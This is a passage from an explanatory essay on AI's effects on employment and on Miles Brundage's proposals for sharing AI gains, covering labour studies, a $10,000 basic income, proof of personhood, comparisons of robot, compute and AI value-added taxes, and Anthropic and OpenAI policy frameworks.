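2/3 + (1/3 × 1/10) = 0.7

of what it was. The firm saves 30% of the labour, not 90%, and cheaper software may lead customers to order more of it. Narayanan notes that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, predicted a decade ago that they would be nearly extinct within five years.

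Brundage could be right about diffusion and Narayanan and Kapoor right about adoption, since a model can reach rival developers in months while a hospital or bank takes decades to reorganise around it. Their views on jobs are harder to reconcile, because losing many millions of jobs within a few years would require many employers to act quickly. That could still happen where work is easy to separate from the rest of a firm. A company that already contracts out its customer calls, for example, has done much of the reorganising and can switch to AI without changing anything else. Narayanan also makes an exception for a sudden jump in progress, such as AI beginning to improve itself, although he doubts that any laboratory milestone would put everyone out of work overnight.

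Surveys give some support to both sides. Genre and Parpais report, from a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions. That is fast adoption for such a new technology, but the firms expected the larger benefits, and a moderately negative effect on employment, to come over the next three years.

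### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the GPT-4 ratings from "GPTs are GPTs".

They find no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show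 no comparable gap.

The 2025 version of the study put the gap at 13%, but it used a different calculation that adjusted for what was happening in each firm. On the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points, not six.

The gap also doesn't measure how many jobs were lost, because it can widen when young people choose different work. Someone who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer has a job, but lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the other. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these firms was only about 2% lower than in November 2022.

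There is some reason to blame AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the declines are mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and that employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, says they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

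Other American researchers disagree about how to read the trends. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites one study of national survey data that found unemployment rose less in occupations more exposed to AI. Another study found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but the decline began in 2022, which is early for AI to be the cause.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg 2026) contrasts this with Amodei's warnings. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen more among people whose jobs involve many tasks that Claude automates. McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year, though he agreed that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened. Hiring can soften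 without raising measured unemployment in those jobs because statisticians usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one does not count as an unemployed programmer.

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms have adopted the technology only modestly.

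None of this tests Brundage's main example. The payroll and unemployment figures cover only workers in the United States, so if an American company replaced a call centre in Manila with AI, the job losses would not appear in them.

### Whether "many millions" can be tested

The forecast is hard to score because Brundage does not name a country. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so if five million of them lost their jobs and found no others, the unemployment rate would rise by about three percentage points. The same number of losses spread across the world would barely change the global rate.

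Brundage means jobs eliminated, whether or not the workers find new ones, because he treats quick re-employment as a separate question. Rising total employment does not refute him, because AI could eliminate millions of jobs while the economy creates even more.

The closest figure to a direct count is still far below Brundage's forecast. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to data from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. At that rate, it would take about five years to reach one million. The count may be too high, since Narayanan argues that companies in financial trouble find it convenient to blame AI for layoffs. It may also be too low, because it misses vacancies that employers leave unfilled. Human resources executives cited by SIEPR, Stanford's economic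 policy institute, say that AI's effects show up more in avoided hiring and merged roles.

There is little sign yet of losses on this scale, but the forecast was for "the next few years", so it could still come true. Amodei's prediction will be easier to judge because it gives an unemployment rate and its period ends in May 2030. The hot-spot forecasts that Brundage asked for would need similar detail, such as how many people will work in Philippine call centres at the end of 2028.

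## How does Brundage think the gains should be shared?

Brundage wants a world in which nobody has to work for a living, but he has said much less about how to pay for it. He has recommended stronger safety nets, payments that reach people worldwide and wider access to computing power. He has asked which kind of tax would work best but has not chosen one.

### Early retirement and the fear of stagnation

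In October 2024, Brundage thought it likely that within years, not decades, AI could bring enough growth for people to retire early and live well, provided policies shared the gains fairly. He did not specify a retirement age or income. He considered ending the obligation to work one of the strongest arguments for building AI. He expected some people to keep working, though perhaps with less incentive, depending on culture and policy.

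This fits with Brundage's worry about job loss, because retiring on a good income is different from losing a job and being unable to pay the rent. But work also gives people company, status and a reason to learn things, which money does not automatically replace. Brundage fears that a "naive shift towards a post-work world" could bring stagnation like that in *WALL-E*, the 2008 Pixar film in which humans live on a spaceship where machines do everything for them. The passengers are comfortable, but they can barely walk and spend their days looking at screens. In February 2025 he asked whether people want early retirement and how society could give them more control over their time without ending up like the film, but he has not offered an answer.

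Shorter working hours might be a safer way to get there. The economist Alex Tabarrok told Fortune (2026) that annual working hours had fallen from nearly 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800, without a matching rise in unemployment. That is encouraging, but the change took 150 years, and employers needed workers throughout. If AI can do most jobs, employers will have much less reason to offer the same pay for fewer hours.

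### Payments to everyone

In his 2023 scorecard, Brundage called for sharing AI's gains worldwide. This would rely on proof of personhood, a way for people to show that they are unique humans without revealing who they are.

A national government can usually check claims for payments against tax files and birth certificates. No equivalent records cover the whole world, and many of the poorest people have no official papers. Without some check, one person could enrol many times, and AI makes it easy to fake the faces, voices and documents needed to do so. In one possible design, an issuer checks that each applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before, then gives them a digital credential. When they claim a payment, cryptography lets them prove that they hold a valid credential and have not already claimed that month, without revealing who they are.

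Brundage concedes that biometric versions raise privacy concerns. To check whether someone has already enrolled, the issuer has to compare their iris or fingerprint with everyone else's, which normally means keeping some record of them all. If that data is stolen, people cannot change their irises as they would a password, and someone who badly needs the money cannot easily refuse a scan. Cryptography can hide who claims a payment, but it does not remove the risk at enrolment or stop people from selling their credentials.

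It also leaves open who would pay. A dollar a day for each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost about $3 trillion a year, or 2-3% of world output. No international body can tax AI companies, so the governments of a few rich countries would have to agree to send much of the money abroad. Getting the money to people would also be hard. Anthropic (2026) notes in its economic policy framework that only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection.

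In August 2025 Brundage suggested testing a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, at about $10,000 a month. Most American trials of guaranteed payments have given people between $500 and $1,500 a month. He thought a trial at the higher amount would show big effects, and that AI-driven growth would make payments of that size feasible "in a few years" (posts on X, reported in *Business Insider*, *Former OpenAI researcher says a $10,000 monthly UBI will be "feasible"*, 2025). The headline of Windows Central's *From OpenAI to open wallets* calls such an income "the only way to survive the AI job collapse", which goes well beyond what he wrote.

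The experiment is a good idea because most Americans couldn't stop working on $1,000 a month, so trials at that level show little about life after work. A trial at $10,000 could give some evidence on whether people stagnate, although participants would know the money was going to end and most of their friends would still have jobs.

The forecast is much harder to defend. A payment of $10,000 a month is $120,000 a year, and the American economy produces about $90,000 per person. If $1,000 a month is what the country can afford today, the economy would have to be ten times larger for $10,000 to take the same share of national income. That would take 24 years at 10% annual growth, and doing it in five would require growth of about 58% a year. A richer country might choose to pay out a larger share, but even after ten years of 10% growth per person, giving every adult $120,000 would cost about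 40% of GDP, while American taxes at all levels of government now raise about 25%.

A negative income tax would cost less than paying everyone. It pays people whose income is below a set level and gives them less as they earn more. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, uses AI agents to assess 24 labour, welfare and tax measures, and recommends building a strategy around a negative income tax. However, the government would need to know people's incomes, which is hard to combine with anonymous worldwide payments.

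### Which tax?

In the October 2024 essay, Brundage asked how a "robot tax" would compare with a compute tax or an AI value-added tax. He also asked whether governments should avoid special taxes on AI and simply treat other taxation as more urgent, for example if returns to capital and labour diverge dramatically. He recommended none of these options and did not define them, and people use the names in different ways. In the comparison below:

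- A robot tax is a charge on a firm that replaces a worker with AI, based on the wage it no longer pays.
- A compute tax is a charge on the computing power used to run the AI.
- An AI value-added tax is a charge on what the AI seller adds, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other firms.

The figures are the author's illustration. An AI service costs $10,000 a year, of which $6,000 pays for compute, and replaces a worker who earned $60,000. The seller buys only compute from other firms, so it adds $4,000 of value. The last column shows an AI that costs $56,000, with the same share spent on compute.

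| 10% levy on | Tax if the AI costs $10,000 | Tax if the AI costs $56,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The lost wage | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Compute | $600 | $3,360 |
| The seller's added value | $400 | $2,240 |

When the AI is cheap, the robot tax raises ten times as much as the compute tax, but none of the three taxes would save the job. An employer that bore the full robot tax would still save $44,000 a year by replacing the worker. The expensive AI saves only $4,000 before tax, so the robot tax would make it cheaper to keep the worker, but the other two taxes would not. A robot tax at this rate would therefore mainly prevent the automation that saves employers the least.

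A charge for replacing workers would also be hard to collect. A new company that never employed anyone would owe nothing, and an established one could say it had cut jobs for other reasons. Employers might also hire fewer people if they expected to pay the charge later.

A compute tax is easier to measure, but it discourages all heavy use of computing, including at a hospital whose doctors use AI to see more patients. It rewards companies for making AI more efficient or moving the work to another country. It would also raise less money as computing got cheaper, even if AI replaced just as many people. Some economists see discouraging use as the tax's purpose. Anthropic's Peter McCrory likened a tax on AI tokens to a carbon or tobacco tax, as a way to curb excessive adoption, according to Zhao (2026) in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*.

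The value-added tax raises the least in this example and discourages firms from selling AI as a separate product. Customers could avoid it by building their own systems, and sellers could do so by including AI in ordinary software. The tax would raise more if the seller ran its own data centre, because much of the $6,000 would then count as the seller's added value.

Taxing profits or capital gains avoids the problem of defining AI. If the employer in the first case keeps its whole $50,000 saving as profit, a 10% profits tax raises $5,000. If competition forces it to cut prices, customers get the saving and the tax raises less. But taxes on capital can discourage useful investment of every kind, and companies can move profits abroad.

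These options are worth examining early because, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out, rich countries rely on taxing labour income, which AI may erode just when the need for redistribution is greatest. ITIF (2026), a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, replies that labour's share of income would have to fall sharply before total tax revenue fell, because the economy would be growing. Both can be right, since revenue could hold steady and still fall far short of what the government needed to support millions of people without work.

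### Access to AI and public investment

In an October 2024 essay, Brundage describes existing plans to widen access to computing power, such as government-provided compute for academics, as generally "too little too late". He also thinks they neglect developing countries, whose situation is quite different. He does not say how much compute anyone should get or who should pay for it.

Brundage wants people to think about how large the gap between free and paid AI should be, not to abolish it. That leaves room for a basic public service alongside better services that people pay for, as with libraries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, goes further and now favours "universal basic compute", according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). This would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed cash payment, which would help someone with a business idea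 more than someone who needs to pay the rent. If people could sell their share, it would work much like cash, except that its value would change with the price of computing.

Brundage's practical concern about education is AI literacy. In February 2025 he complained that companies had explained their technology poorly, so some people relied on it too much and others too little. He knew of no company that had published evidence that its interface helped users judge when to trust AI. He also wanted more discussion of what education should be for in the long run, a harder question if people no longer need it to get a job.

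He wants governments to do more to promote useful applications, but leaves open what they should subsidise. He thinks projects that use AI for good causes are inefficient, mainly because charities and governments lack technical expertise. He asks which problems markets will solve on their own, when a purpose-built system is better than a general one, and when to subsidise existing technology rather than create something new. His 2023 scorecard mentions purchase guarantees for vaccines as a successful case of governments steering technology. A government could similarly promise to pay for an AI tutor in a language with too few paying customers, and would owe nothing if nobody built one that worked.

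### How much redistribution would be needed?

Tabarrok argues in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, a September 2026 Marginal Revolution post, that AI may require much less redistribution than people assume. Workers' total income is GDP multiplied by labour's share, so they can earn more from a smaller share if GDP grows fast enough.

Suppose that income per head would grow by 2% a year without AI and that labour gets 60% of it. If AI raises growth to 10%, the share that leaves workers' average income no lower after ten years is

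60% × (1.02 ÷ 1.10)¹⁰ ≈ 28%

With 5% growth, it is about 45%. Tabarrok applies this to three views of the future. The transfer is the amount that would return workers as a group to what they would have earned without AI.

| View of AI | Annual growth | Labour's share after ten years | Transfer needed (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic economist | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| Optimistic economist | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
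| Technology optimist | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

In the last row, the transfer is surprisingly modest even though labour's share collapses, but only because growth is very rapid. If labour's share fell to 22.9% while growth was only 2.1%, the transfer would be more than a third of GDP. Tabarrok acknowledges that redistribution becomes very difficult in a case like that.

An average can also stay the same while many people lose their income. If ten workers earn $60,000 each, and AI leaves five with no pay and doubles the pay of the other five, the average is still $60,000, so the calculation would show no need for a transfer.

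*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models something similar for the United States. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, reports that restoring the income of cognitive occupations would take about 9% of GDP.

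Tabarrok thinks this makes the problem look too hard. As accountants retire, young people can train as nurses instead of replacing them. Governments can also help workers by shifting taxes from labour to consumption. If workers receive 45% of income and account for a similar share of consumption, each dollar of tax shifted saves them a dollar in labour tax and costs them 45 cents in consumption tax, a net gain of 55 cents. As evidence that governments can pay large sums quickly, he cites American unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation to slaveowners after abolition, a single payment of roughly 5% of GDP.

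These replies work better over ten years than over four. Tabarrok admits that retirement and new entrants would not do much by 2030, and Brundage expects many of the job losses to come within a few years. A tax cut on wages would not help people who have lost their wages entirely. The historical payments were also temporary and smaller than 9% of GDP, and the slaveowners had far more political influence than most unemployed people do.

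Brundage's goal would also take far more redistribution than Tabarrok's calculation suggests. Tabarrok calculates how much it would take to keep workers as well off as they would have been without AI, assuming most of them still earn something. If nobody had to work and labour income fell to zero, replacing what workers would have earned without AI would take 28% of GDP, even after ten years of 10% growth. People might need less if they already owned some of the capital.

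### Spreading ownership in advance

The richest 10% of Americans own 93% of equities, according to Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, which argues for "pre-distribution", or giving people a share of the wealth in advance instead of taxing the owners later. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* likewise objects to plans that rely entirely on redistribution. One political advantage of ownership is that a government can cut a benefit in its next budget more easily than it can take away shares people already own. Epoch AI describes a spectrum of control over capital. At one end, people on a basic income can influence the underlying capital only in limited ways, such as by voting. At the other end, they control it themselves, but could then sell it cheaply or lose it in bad investments.

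Anthropic's June 2026 framework would give people investments early and more help as unemployment rises. At around 5% unemployment, it would extend the investment accounts that the US government now opens for newborns, first to young adults entering work and workers in jobs exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts. Anthropic admits that the accounts grow too slowly to compensate people who lose their jobs soon. At 10% a year, $1,000 becomes only about $2,600 in ten years.

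The framework also proposes grants for training linked to particular employers, to spread skills in advance. Anthropic cites significant income gains from short programmes of this kind and mixed evidence on traditional government retraining. But it accepts that retraining may fail if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy.

If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would support extending unemployment benefits automatically. It would also support rules to slow displacement, provided they applied to every firm. If unemployment passed its historical peak, it would consider taxes on tokens, compute or revenue, along with a basic income and public wealth funds. It says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case, so it hasn't settled the tax question that Brundage asked in 2024 either.

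OpenAI suggested more radical measures in April 2026, but committed itself to less. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. The Decoder reports that the ideas include a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* explains that the fund would include citizens with no investments, and Fortune (2026) adds that AI companies would provide part of its initial money. OpenAI also wants access to AI to be considered as basic as literacy or electricity, which is close to Brundage's concern about have-nots.

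According to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026), Altman floated the idea in July that leading AI companies could give the United States a 5% stake. If five companies worth $1 trillion each did so, the stakes would be worth $250 billion, or about $735 per American. That would be far too little to retire on unless the companies became many times more valuable.

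Both companies' plans are also mainly for Americans. Anthropic says its principles apply everywhere and urges other countries to build better payment systems, but its detailed proposals are for the United States. OpenAI's fund would be national. A call-centre worker in Manila who lost a job to American AI would get nothing from either the accounts or the fund. The worldwide payments Brundage recommended in 2023 would include that worker.
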